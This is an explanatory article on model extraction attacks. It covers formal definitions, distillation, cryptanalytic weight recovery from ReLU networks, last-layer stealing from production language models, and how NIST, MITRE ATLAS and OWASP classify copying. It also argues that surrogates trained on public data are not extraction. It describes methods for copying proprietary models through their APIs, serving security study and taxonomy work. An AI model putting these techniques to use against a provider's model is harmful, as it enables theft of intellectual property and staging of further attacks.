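# What counts as a model extraction attack, and when a surrogate trained on public data is not one

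## Models, queries and six ways to end up with a similar model

A model extraction attack, also called model stealing, produces a copy of a machine learning model from information the model reveals, usually its answers to queries. Lowd and Meek described an early attack, against linear classifiers, in 2005. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2023) and found that most of the research dates from 2016 or later. People can also arrive at a similar model without using the original. For example, two teams that train classifiers on the same sort of photographs for the same task will get classifiers that agree most of the time. Writers on the subject disagree about where to draw the line between copying and independent work, and about which criteria should determine it.

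The *target model* is the one someone wants to copy. Papers also call it the victim or the oracle. A *surrogate model* is one that someone trains to stand in for the target, whatever the training data. Other papers call it a substitute, proxy, knockoff, student or clone.

### What a model is, and what its users get to see

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) write a trained model as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. For an image classifier, *x* is a picture represented as a list of numbers (150,528 of them for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels), and *f(x)* is the picture's class, from a fixed set such as lighthouse, garbage truck and carrot. The output for a given picture depends on the function's parameters, which are called weights in a neural network. A large classifier has many millions of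 weights. To set them, the developer collects pictures labelled with the right answers, chooses an architecture (the number, type and width of the layers) and runs a training program that gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the labels.

The finished model is therefore a file of numbers and a description of the architecture. Anyone who has both has *white-box access* and can run the model on their own computer, inspect it or change it. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and sell answers through an API, which lets a customer's program send an input over the internet and get an output back. A customer who sees only inputs and outputs has *black-box access*. A *query* is one input sent to the target model, together with the output it returns.

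How much an answer contains depends on the service. In AWS's documentation for Rekognition, a commercial image-labelling API, the example is a photograph with a lighthouse, the sea and a rock, for which the API returns all three names, each with a level of confidence. An example answer in Google Cloud's documentation has the label "Street" with a score of 0.87294734. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists the possible outputs from least to most informative: the most likely label alone, that label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities in its last step. Experiments on extraction differ in which of these they assume. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) assumes the least informative output, a single label per picture.

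All those decimal places matter. Take logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It decides between two classes by computing

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

where *w* holds one weight for each of the *d* numbers in the input and *β* is one further constant. If the API returns this value precisely, anyone can invert the formula and read off *w·x + β*. So each query yields one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 random queries are, with high probability, enough to solve for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues attacked Amazon's service this way (they had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts). They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier so well that the copy matched the original on every input they tested. When an API returned only labels, their attacks on some types of model needed up to 100 times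 as many queries.

Large neural networks are harder to extract with algebra. In the great majority of the attacks surveyed by Oliynyk and colleagues, the attacker instead collects the target's outputs and trains a surrogate on them.

### Training on another model's answers

The technique gets its name, *distillation*, from its ordinary use in engineering. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted one small model to the predictions of a large ensemble (a group of models that work together). The ensemble was accurate but took much more computation to run than the small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the method further and named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

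Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs. On that view, someone can pass the knowledge on without looking at the weights. They thought the method had been held back because people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different shape could have the same knowledge.

They also explain why probabilities teach more than labels do. A good classifier that gets a picture of a BMW will put nearly all the probability on the right class. It will also give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". A bare label throws this away, and it is exactly the part that shows how the teacher tends to generalize. To make such small numbers usable, Hinton and colleagues add a *temperature*, *T*, to the formula that turns logits *z* into probabilities *q*:

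$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 5 and 0. At the normal setting, *T* = 1, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, and the difference between the last two would hardly affect a student's training. At *T* = 5 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student trains on these softened values, also at *T* = 5, and uses *T* = 1 afterwards.

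An experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests that a model's outputs can reveal a good deal about kinds of input that nobody sent it. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained only on the labels, made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's softened output probabilities, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still learned to recognize threes, because the large network's outputs for other digits contain information about which of them look a bit like a 3. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its learned bias for that class (a constant added to the score) was too low. After the researchers raised the bias, the network classified 98.6% of the threes correctly.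 They chose the size of the increase by its effect on the test set, so this figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy.

The three researchers worked at Google and were not attacking anyone's model. They used the same method to compress ten speech-recognition models into one, starting from a version of the acoustic model behind Android voice search. But some of these methods work just as well for an outsider, such as an API customer, who sees only the outputs of a finished model. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) note in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that an adversary can use any form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's outputs alone and trains after the teacher is finished.

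### Why anyone would want a copy

Security researchers describe an attack with a *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary wants, what they know beforehand and what access they have. For example, an adversary attacking an image classifier might want an equally good classifier, and might know the task and have a stock of public photographs but not know the target's architecture. They might be able to send the target 100,000 images and get back one label for each. An attack's result means little without a threat model, because copying a model is easier with its original training images and full probabilities than with neither. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers for their 2025 study and had to reconstruct most of the threat models from the experiments, because only a small share of the papers stated one, and some of those didn't follow it.

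Jagielski and colleagues sort the adversary's motives into theft and reconnaissance.

A thief copies a model to avoid the cost of developing one, which includes data, labels, computation and expert time. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model with 340 million parameters for which a single training run cost 61,000 dollars in hardware, and the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. Querying a model is much cheaper. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries to models that its customers offered for sale. At that price, answers for 1.3 million pictures would have cost 650 dollars, though the thief would still have to pay for training the surrogate. A customer may also want a copy just to avoid the fees and daily limits.

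An adversary engaged in reconnaissance wants the copy to prepare another attack on the target, rather than to use as a product. The standard case is the adversarial example, a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Such changes are easiest to find using the model's weights. An API customer doesn't have the target's weights, so they search for changes using the weights of their own surrogate and then try the altered picture on the target. This often works if the two models are similar. Tramèr and colleagues point to spam filters and malware detectors as obvious targets. Other adversaries use a surrogate to find out whether a particular record was in the target's training data, which is a breach of privacy if the record is, for example, a medical file.

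A thief wants a copy that gives right answers and doesn't want it to repeat the target's mistakes, whereas a copy made for reconnaissance is often valuable because it repeats them. The formal definitions of extraction are based on this difference.

### Six cases

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on private photographs and sells access to it through an API. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, and the API returns a probability for every class. Someone else, whom we'll call the builder because "attacker" would presume an attack, ends up with a classifier that does the same job. This could have happened in at least six ways.

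1. The builder sends the target public photographs and trains a surrogate on its answers. Jagielski and colleagues did this with a target that had learned from 1 billion Instagram pictures. Their own pictures came from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, and they ignored the labels that came with it.
2. The builder does the same with computer-generated inputs. Papers often call this a "data-free" attack, although, as Oliynyk and colleagues remark, the program that generates the inputs has frequently learned from real pictures.
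3. The builder trains on a public labelled dataset and never contacts the target. With ImageNet, this means the same photographs as Jagielski and colleagues sent to their target, but with ImageNet's own labels. They trained such models too, for comparison.
4. The builder trains on pictures and labels that an unrelated model generated, and never contacts the target.
5. Other people have queried the target and then published or sold its answers. The builder trains on these *second-hand outputs* and sends no query at all.
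6. The builder takes the file of weights, by breaking into the server or with the help of an employee.

Models built as in cases 3 and 4 are *no-query surrogates*, meaning they were trained without querying the target or using any of its outputs. In case 6, the builder has the original model and so doesn't train a surrogate. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, counts break-ins and insider disloyalty as ways to commit model theft but keeps the term "model extraction" for copying through queries. Many other authors use the two terms interchangeably.

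Which of the six are model extraction, and which feature decides it?

One possible test for extraction is whether the builder queries the target, which happens only in cases 1 and 2. But in case 5 someone else queried it, and it isn't obvious why it should matter whose account the requests came from.

Resemblance is another possible criterion, but a builder who uses only a public dataset can come close to the target just by training an accurate model. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of a set of pictures, both are right on at least 80% of them, so they agree on at least 80%, even if they were built independently.

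A third possibility is to ask whether information flowed from the target into the new model. In case 6 it was copied wholesale, and in cases 1, 2 and 5 it came through the target's answers. In case 3 there was no such flow. Case 4 depends on whether the model that generated the pictures and labels was really "unrelated" to the target. If that model had itself learned from the target's answers, some of the information in them would have reached the new model without the builder knowing.

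Purpose and permission can also differ. A competitor who wants a free product and a researcher who wants to test the API's defences might send the same photographs and train the same network. A company's terms of service may withhold permission. If the company that owns the target sends it public photographs and trains a smaller model on the outputs, it has done everything in case 1, and Hinton and colleagues would call that distillation.

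## What the formal definitions require

Tramèr and colleagues gave the first general statement of the attack in 2016. In it, an adversary with black-box access to a target model *f* tries to learn a model *f̂* that "closely approximates, or even matches" *f*. Research on learning a function by querying it is older, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1991 paper by Baum.

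That sentence combines two conditions. The *access* condition specifies what the adversary may use, here the target's answers. The *success criterion* specifies what the result has to match and how closely. Later definitions make both more precise. It helps to keep them separate because a model can meet the success criterion even if its builder had no access to the target.

To measure closeness, Tramèr and colleagues use two error rates. The test error is the share of a test set *D* on which the two models give different labels:

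$$R_{\text{test}}(f,\hat f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} d\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

where *d* is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 if they aren't. The right answer *y* plays no part in the sum. The uniform error is the same share over inputs drawn at random from everything the model accepts. For an image classifier nearly all such inputs look like static on a television, so two models can have a low test error and a high uniform error.

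### Four goals

Jagielski and colleagues write the target as *O*, for oracle. An extraction algorithm *A* with access to *O* outputs a model *Ô*, written *A(O)* → *Ô*. They define four goals, which differ in how much of *O* must be reproduced by *Ô*.

*Exact extraction* is the strictest. The copy must have the target's architecture and every one of its weights:

$$\hat{O}_\theta = O_\theta$$

For many kinds of network, nobody can recover the exact weights from outputs alone, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Most of the research on recovering weights concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network with one input and one neuron might compute 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6), which is 0 up to *x* = 2 and then rises by 6 per unit. Networks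 that compute 1·ReLU(6*x* − 12) and 6·ReLU(*x* − 2) give the same outputs, so no query can distinguish the three.

Rescaling isn't the only problem. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, the output stays the same, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. One can also add a "dead" neuron, which never contributes to the output. The most that inputs and outputs can reveal is the family of networks to which the target belongs. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call exact extraction a strawman. (The builder in case 6 does get an exact copy, but not by querying.)

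*Functional equivalence* drops the demand on the weights and keeps the one on behaviour. The copy must give the target's output on every possible input:

$$\forall x\in\mathcal X:\quad \hat{O}(x)=O(x)$$

*Fidelity* is agreement on a chosen distribution of inputs. The adversary tries to maximise

$$\Pr_{x\sim D_F}\big[S(\hat{O}(x),O(x))\big]$$

where *D_F* is the distribution and *S* a measure of similarity. Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as similar when the most likely class is the same. The choice of *D_F* depends on what the copy is for. Someone preparing adversarial examples would care about slightly altered pictures more than about ordinary ones. A functionally equivalent model has perfect fidelity on all distributions.

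*Task accuracy* is the probability of a right answer:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\big[\arg\max \hat{O}(x)=y\big]$$

Here *D_A* is the true distribution of inputs and their correct labels, and arg max picks the most likely class. The formula does not include the target *O*. This is the goal of a thief, who wants to match or beat the target's score.

### Extraction as active learning

Jagielski and colleagues do not specify how many queries *A* may send or how reliably it must succeed. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) specifies both by treating extraction as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labeled.

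A learner that chooses its inputs can need far fewer labels than one that gets random examples. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the label is −1 to the left of an unknown boundary and +1 to the right. With random labelled examples, a learner needs on the order of 1/*ε* of them to locate the boundary with an error of *ε*. If it can choose the points, it can use binary search and needs about log₂(1/*ε*) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000.

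In most applications the learner picks from a pool of real examples, since human annotators struggle to label invented ones. An API will label anything. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore use the variant called query synthesis, in which the learner makes up its own inputs. Their definition goes as follows. The adversary knows a class of models *F* (all linear classifiers, say) but not which member *f\** the server holds. They send at most *q* inputs, receive the labels and output a model *f̂*. The experiment succeeds if the error of *f̂*, by some measure fixed beforehand, is at most *ε*. An *ε*-extraction attack with complexity *q* and confidence *γ* is an adversary for whom

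$$\Pr[\text{success}]\ \ge\ \gamma\quad\text{for every } f^{*}\in F$$

Any query-synthesis learning algorithm is therefore also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. For example, an existing algorithm for learning a linear classifier with *d* weights becomes an attack that needs about 2*d* log(1/*ε*) queries.

The words "for every" matter for surrogates built without queries. If *q* is 0, the adversary's output cannot depend on which model the server holds. If two models in the class differ by more than 2*ε* and the error measure behaves like a distance, no single *f̂* lies within *ε* of both, so the adversary can't have a confidence above one half against each of them. Suppose the company in the six cases had trained its classifier to label every lighthouse a carrot. A surrogate trained on the classifier's answers would learn to do the same, while one trained on ImageNet's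 own labels would still label them lighthouses.

So this definition excludes no-query surrogates, but only because its success criterion applies to a method across all possible targets. A company that suspects a rival can't check that criterion, because it is comparing one finished model with one target. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also assume the adversary knows nothing about the data distribution. A real builder often has photographs much like those the target was trained on, which makes some members of *F* far more likely than others.

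### How hard functional equivalence is

Jagielski and colleagues prove that functionally equivalent extraction is intractable in the worst case. They construct small networks that output zero everywhere except inside one tiny box of inputs. An adversary has to find the box, and each query that misses it rules out only one possible location. With 3*k* neurons in a layer and *p* possible values for each input, this can take on the order of *pᵏ* queries. If the inputs are pixels with 256 possible values, a layer of 30 neurons (*k* = 10) can require on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴.

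"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" also proves that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both. No known algorithm can do it efficiently for all networks as they grow. The proof relies on a classic hard problem, building a network that gives a non-zero output only if some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Another theorem, taken from Das and others, shows that some learning algorithms need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth to copy a deep network with random weights with high fidelity. It applies to algorithms that use only noisy averages over their data, as ordinary training by gradient descent does.

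Nobody trains a classifier to output zero almost everywhere, though, and a trained network may be much easier to copy than the worst case. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated extraction as codebreaking, with the network as the cipher and the weights as the key. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they replaced perfect equality with a version that has two tolerances. Models *f* and *g* are (*ε*, *δ*)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs *S* if

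$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\epsilon\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

So the outputs may differ by up to *ε*, and on a share *δ* of the inputs they may differ by more.

The attack exploits the bends in a ReLU network's output. In the earlier example, 2·ReLU(3*x* − 6), queries at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 return 0, 0, 0, 6 and 12. The output bends at *x* = 2, where its slope changes by 6, and this lets the adversary recover the neuron up to rescaling. In a larger network, the adversary searches for the points where individual neurons switch on or off, measures the change of slope in many directions, and works out the first layer's weights. They can then subtract the effect of that layer and attack the next one in the same way. In 2020 the method copied a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the target's by at most about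 3 parts in 100 million. The adversary had to know the architecture, choose inputs freely and receive outputs at full precision.

Researchers have since removed some of these conditions, one at a time. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, described an attack that needed only labels, but the number of queries doubled with each additional neuron. In 2025 Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others published a label-only attack and said the work it requires grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed this. The claim assumes that each neuron is on for half of the inputs, but in practice some neurons are almost always on, which can defeat the attack. Ito and colleagues' own method produces a copy that is right as long as those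 neurons are on and the ones that are almost always off are off. With ten such neurons, each in its less common state on one input in 10,000, the copy is right at least 99.9% of the time. They stressed that both attacks were still theoretical.

Attacks have also been extended to deeper networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier work had recovered neurons' weights only in networks of at most three layers, and extended the method to deeper ones. By September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo had a complete label-only attack, described in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, that worked on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Shen and colleagues recovered the number and width of the layers along with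 the weights, so hiding the architecture offers little protection for networks of this type. However, their attack needed the raw outputs, and the networks were again small and fully connected.

These are advances, but the networks are far smaller than any commercial image classifier. The published attacks still cannot achieve functional equivalence for a target like the one in the six cases.

When the API returns only labels, the definition has to change. Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged, so the logits can't be recovered even in principle. Ito and colleagues therefore call two classifiers *ε*-functionally equivalent if they give the same label with probability at least 1 − *ε* on a stated distribution of inputs. This is the fidelity formula of Jagielski and colleagues with a threshold added. How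 much such a result means depends on the distribution, and Ito and colleagues used random noise rather than pictures.

### What a model can match without any queries

The task-accuracy formula doesn't contain the target. If the builder in case 3 trains on ImageNet's own labels and gets a classifier as accurate as the company's, that classifier fully meets the task-accuracy criterion. It fails only the access condition, which requires that the model came out of *A(O)*, so it is not an extraction.

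Even the access condition has a gap if the notation is read literally. An algorithm with access to *O* could ignore the oracle and train on ImageNet instead. Chandrasekaran and colleagues likewise allow *at most* *q* queries, which includes none. To exclude these cases, the condition must require the algorithm to use the target's answers, not just have access to them.

Independent models that are good at the same task agree on most inputs, so fidelity may be a weaker test than it looks, even though its formula includes the target. How often the models agree depends on how many errors they share. In a two-class task with 1,000 test inputs, for example, the target and an independently trained model might each get 100 wrong.

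If the errors are independent, the second model errs on a tenth of the inputs that the target gets wrong, so about 10 errors overlap. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the models agree on those 10. The target alone is wrong on 90 inputs, and the second model alone is wrong on another 90. They disagree on these 180 and agree on the other 820.

Errors usually aren't independent, though. A blurred or oddly cropped picture is hard for every model. Jagielski and colleagues found a related pattern in typical pictures when they trained 90 models on images of clothing. By some measures of how typical a picture is of its class, nearly all the models gave the same answer on about the most typical half of the test set. If 60 of the 100 errors overlap, each of the two models is wrong alone on only 40 inputs, and they agree on 920.

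| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| 10 | 810 | 10 | 820 |
| 60 | 860 | 60 | 920 |
| 100 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

With *k* shared errors, the two models agree on 800 + 2*k* inputs. With more than two classes they can agree on fewer, because they can give different wrong answers to the same input. A flawless model would agree with the target on only 900 inputs, fewer than the independent model that shares 60 of its errors. So 92% agreement does not prove copying. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence, and Oliynyk and colleagues point out that it can be a coincidence.

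A real copy may not score much higher than 92%. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on a target's answers for the clothing pictures, where test accuracy was about 90%, and the surrogates matched the target on 93.4% of the test pictures. Using the target's random starting weights and order of training examples raised the figure only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from slight variation in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic. The comparison with 92% is rough because these pictures had ten classes rather than two, but agreement in the low nineties is possible with or without copying.

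The surrogates did much worse off the test set, matching the target on only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. This is why functional equivalence is a very different criterion from fidelity on ordinary pictures. Nothing in the task would lead two builders to assign the same class to a patch of static, so a match to seven decimal places across the whole input space would be very hard to explain by independent training. In practice, requiring functional equivalence is therefore enough to exclude surrogates built without queries. But most attacks on large classifiers aim at task accuracy or at fidelity on natural images, and for those goals the access condition has to exclude such surrogates.

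### Recovering only a part

So far the result has always been a model that someone could run. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovers a single layer and also calls this model stealing.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W* to get a score (a logit) for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. One of Meta's LLaMA models has 32,000 possible tokens, but its *h*, called the hidden dimension, is only 4,096, so all its lists of 32,000 scores lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If an adversary collects the scores for more than *h* random prompts, each new list will be a combination of earlier ones, and the number of lists collected before this starts is *h*. In a check on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the number of lists that were not combinations of earlier ones levelled off at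 2,048, which is the true value of *h*.

The same lists reveal the matrix, up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*:

$$\tilde{W}=W\cdot G$$

Exact recovery of *W* is impossible for such models, for much the same reason as with the rescaled neurons. Commercial APIs didn't return all the scores, so the researchers reconstructed them by sending queries that raised the scores of chosen tokens. They extracted the whole layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer further down and finds that the shape of the recoverable data can reveal a bottleneck there that counting dimensions misses.

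None of this gives the adversary a language model, because the last layer can't generate text without the others. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no way to extend the attacks that recover entire ReLU networks to production language models. These models are far larger, take text instead of freely adjustable numbers, contain components that those attacks can't handle, and return outputs of limited precision.

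Whether recovering one layer counts as extraction depends on whether the definition requires a usable copy. The 2016 wording does, so one layer doesn't qualify, because it doesn't approximate *f*. Oliynyk and colleagues use a broader taxonomy, in which an adversary can steal a model's behaviour or one of its exact properties: the weights, the architecture or the hyperparameters (settings that the developer chose for training). They include an attack by Wang and Gong in which the adversary already has the model's weights, and so a perfect copy, and uses them to recover a hyperparameter. Jagielski and colleagues treat recovering hyperparameters and architecture as separate from their own subject, though compatible with it.

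The broader view seems right for security, because a company may want to keep its model's size secret as much as its behaviour. "Partial extraction" is a reasonable name for recovering such a detail, as long as nobody takes it to mean that a working copy exists. The attack then succeeds if it recovers a correct fact about the target, and access to the target matters as much as before. LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192. Someone who guesses that a rival's model also uses 4,096 may well be right, but the guess is not extraction because it didn't involve access to that model.

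## How security taxonomies classify copying

Security organisations define model extraction in taxonomies, which name each type of attack, define it without formulas and place it in a larger scheme. They sort attacks by criteria that the formal definitions leave out, such as the harm an attack does and the stage of an operation at which it occurs.

### NIST's definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary terminology for attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It defines model extraction as a "type of privacy attack that extracts details of the model architecture and/or parameters".

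Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, by the property they violate. An availability attack stops other people from using the system, an integrity attack makes it give wrong answers, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted or proprietary information. Elsewhere in computer security, such a leak would be called a breach of confidentiality, but machine learning security researchers tend to use "privacy" for a company's secrets as well as a patient's. Model extraction is a privacy attack that targets the model itself, while some other privacy attacks target the training data.

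The chapter on privacy attacks describes the attacker's access, which the glossary definition doesn't mention. The attacker submits queries to a model that a cloud provider has trained and wants to keep confidential. NIST defines query access as the capability to send queries to a trained model and get back predictions or generated content. It is one of six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive system might have. Others include control of the training data and control of the source code.

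Every customer of an API has query access, and so do attackers with different aims. One might search for adversarial examples by trial and error, and another might send inputs designed to waste the provider's energy. In this scheme, querying counts as model extraction only if the attacker uses it to learn about the model's architecture or parameters.

Taken literally, that excludes much of what researchers call extraction. The builder in case 1 could train a surrogate with half as many layers as the target and no weights in common with it. They would have a working copy without knowing the target's architecture or any of its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues evidently don't mean to exclude this, since they list machine learning among extraction techniques and describe one possible result as a different model with similar performance on the task. They call that model functionally equivalent,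 although Jagielski and colleagues, whose results they are summarising, use the term to mean that two models give the same output on every possible input.

The definition fits the recovery of a language model's last layer much better. The weights in that layer are parameters, and its hidden dimension is part of the architecture. Someone who recovers them has extracted details of both but does not have a model that can generate text.

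Vassilev and colleagues discuss surrogates trained without queries in their chapter on evasion, an integrity violation in which an attacker fools a model with adversarial examples. The attacker can prepare these examples using a substitute model. They note that Papernot and others trained the substitute with queries to the target, while several other teams trained a group of models without explicitly querying it. The evasion chapter covers both approaches, so the taxonomy classifies a surrogate by what the attacker does with it.

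The attack can work without queries because different models learn decision boundaries (the borders between classes) that partly overlap. An alteration that pushes a picture across a border in one model therefore often does the same in another. Demontis and others identified two main factors in whether an attack transfers, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. Neither factor requires the surrogate to have learned from the target's answers.

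No-query surrogates should also be kept apart from extraction for a practical reason, which is that defenses against extraction don't affect them. Vassilev and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious ones and designing systems that leak less through their hardware. They warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around all of these defenses. Someone who trains a surrogate on ImageNet's own labels doesn't need to get around them, and could continue even if the company shut down its API.

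### Proxies and extraction in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* separates tactics, an adversary's aims at each stage of an operation, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. Each technique has a number and a maturity rating of feasible, demonstrated or realized.

The catalogue's word for a surrogate is "proxy". MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, technique AML.T0005, covers models that let an adversary work offline as if they had complete access to the target. It has three forms:

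- *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* (AML.T0005.000): the adversary collects data, architectures or pre-trained models that are representative of the target, and trains a proxy from them. They can use it to check an attack "without interacting with the target model".
- *Train Proxy via Replication* (AML.T0005.001): the adversary queries the target's API repeatedly and trains a separate model with the answers as labels.
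- *Use Pre-Trained Model* (AML.T0005.002): the adversary takes an off-the-shelf model and uses it as the proxy.

MITRE lists training proxy models under *AI Attack Staging*, the tactic of preparing an attack on a particular target. Suppose someone wants the company's classifier to miss lighthouses. They train a proxy on a public set of labelled photographs, then use it to work out how to alter a picture of a lighthouse. Both steps are staging, and the company has not yet received any requests. MITRE notes that this can make staging techniques hard to mitigate.

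MITRE classifies copying a model for its own sake under a different technique, *Extract AI Model* (AML.T0024.002). This is a form of exfiltration through the API, alongside attacks that recover information about the training data. The adversary queries the target repeatedly, uses the answers as labels and trains a separate model that mimics it. MITRE describes the same method in nearly identical words in its entry on replication.

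MITRE distinguishes replicating a model from extracting it by what the copy is for. A replicated proxy helps the adversary craft inputs that evade the target or flood it with false detections. An extracted model is a functional copy that lets the adversary avoid paying for each query, and MITRE connects it with the theft of intellectual property. Jagielski and colleagues made the same distinction between reconnaissance and theft. MITRE also gives the same method, querying a model and training on its answers, a maturity rating of "realized" as extraction but only "demonstrated" as replication.

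Sorting by purpose helps a company decide what to prepare for, since a lost customer and a fooled malware detector call for different responses. It's less useful for deciding what counts as extraction, because the company sees only the queries, which could be identical in the two cases, and an adversary might use one copy for both purposes. It seems more sensible to treat replication as model extraction too, whatever the copy is for. This reasoning doesn't extend to proxies trained from gathered artifacts, because they differ in method as well as purpose.

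The builder in case 3 may not be an adversary. The entries in ATLAS describe what adversaries do, so training a classifier on ImageNet doesn't by itself count as preparing an attack. If the builder only wants a product to sell, they aren't staging an attack, and the entry on extraction doesn't fit either because they made no queries.

A proxy can also move from one category to another. Someone who built it without querying the target may then send the target a few altered pictures to see whether they work. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, *Verify Attack*, and notes that the company may find it hard to detect because it can take so few queries. The proxy remains a no-query surrogate if these queries are used only to test the pictures. But the entry on transferring attacks between models mentions that adversaries may also incorporate the results into their training process. A proxy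 retrained on those results has learned from the target's answers, even if only a little.

It also doesn't matter whose account the queries come from. An entry that MITRE added in March 2026 covers services that resell access to AI models and spread the traffic over many accounts (some stolen) and cloud platforms. Adversaries use these services for large-scale distillation, which MITRE still classifies as exfiltration through the API. The adversary's own requests still reach the target through the reseller, whereas in case 5 the builder gets answers to requests that other people made.

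### OWASP and the academic surveys

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software risks, had an entry for model theft in an earlier list for language-model applications. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* includes extraction in a broader entry called "Unbounded Consumption", which covers services that let users make excessive and uncontrolled requests. Such requests can exhaust a service's capacity, run up its costs or yield enough answers to copy the model. The entry therefore does not cover a surrogate that was built without any requests to the service.

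OWASP distinguishes two kinds of copying. In extraction through the API, the attacker collects enough outputs to build a partial or "shadow" model. In functional replication, the attacker uses the target to generate synthetic data and fine-tunes another model on it. OWASP presents replication as a way around traditional query-based extraction, which is misleading because generating data with the target requires querying it.

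Academic surveys draw the boundaries differently. Oliynyk and colleagues, described above, sort attacks by whether the adversary steals the model's behaviour or one of its exact properties. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls one class of attacks "data-driven". These attacks also query the target, so the term does not cover training on public data alone.

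Another survey from the same year, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, broadens the term in a different way by including attacks that recover training data or prompts, such as the hidden instructions a developer puts in front of a user's message. Vassilev and colleagues put each of these in its own class, which is clearer. The hidden instructions are not part of the trained model, and a developer can rewrite them without changing its weights. An attacker who gets a chatbot to repeat somebody's telephone number from its training data has breached that person's privacy but is no closer to having a copy of the chatbot.

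### Weight theft and side channels

In case 6 the builder takes the file of weights. The taxonomy's scope excludes this, although by the wording of NIST's glossary it should be the clearest case of model extraction, because the file contains every parameter. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the computers that run the models to ordinary cybersecurity, and breaking into a server works in much the same way whatever the server stores.

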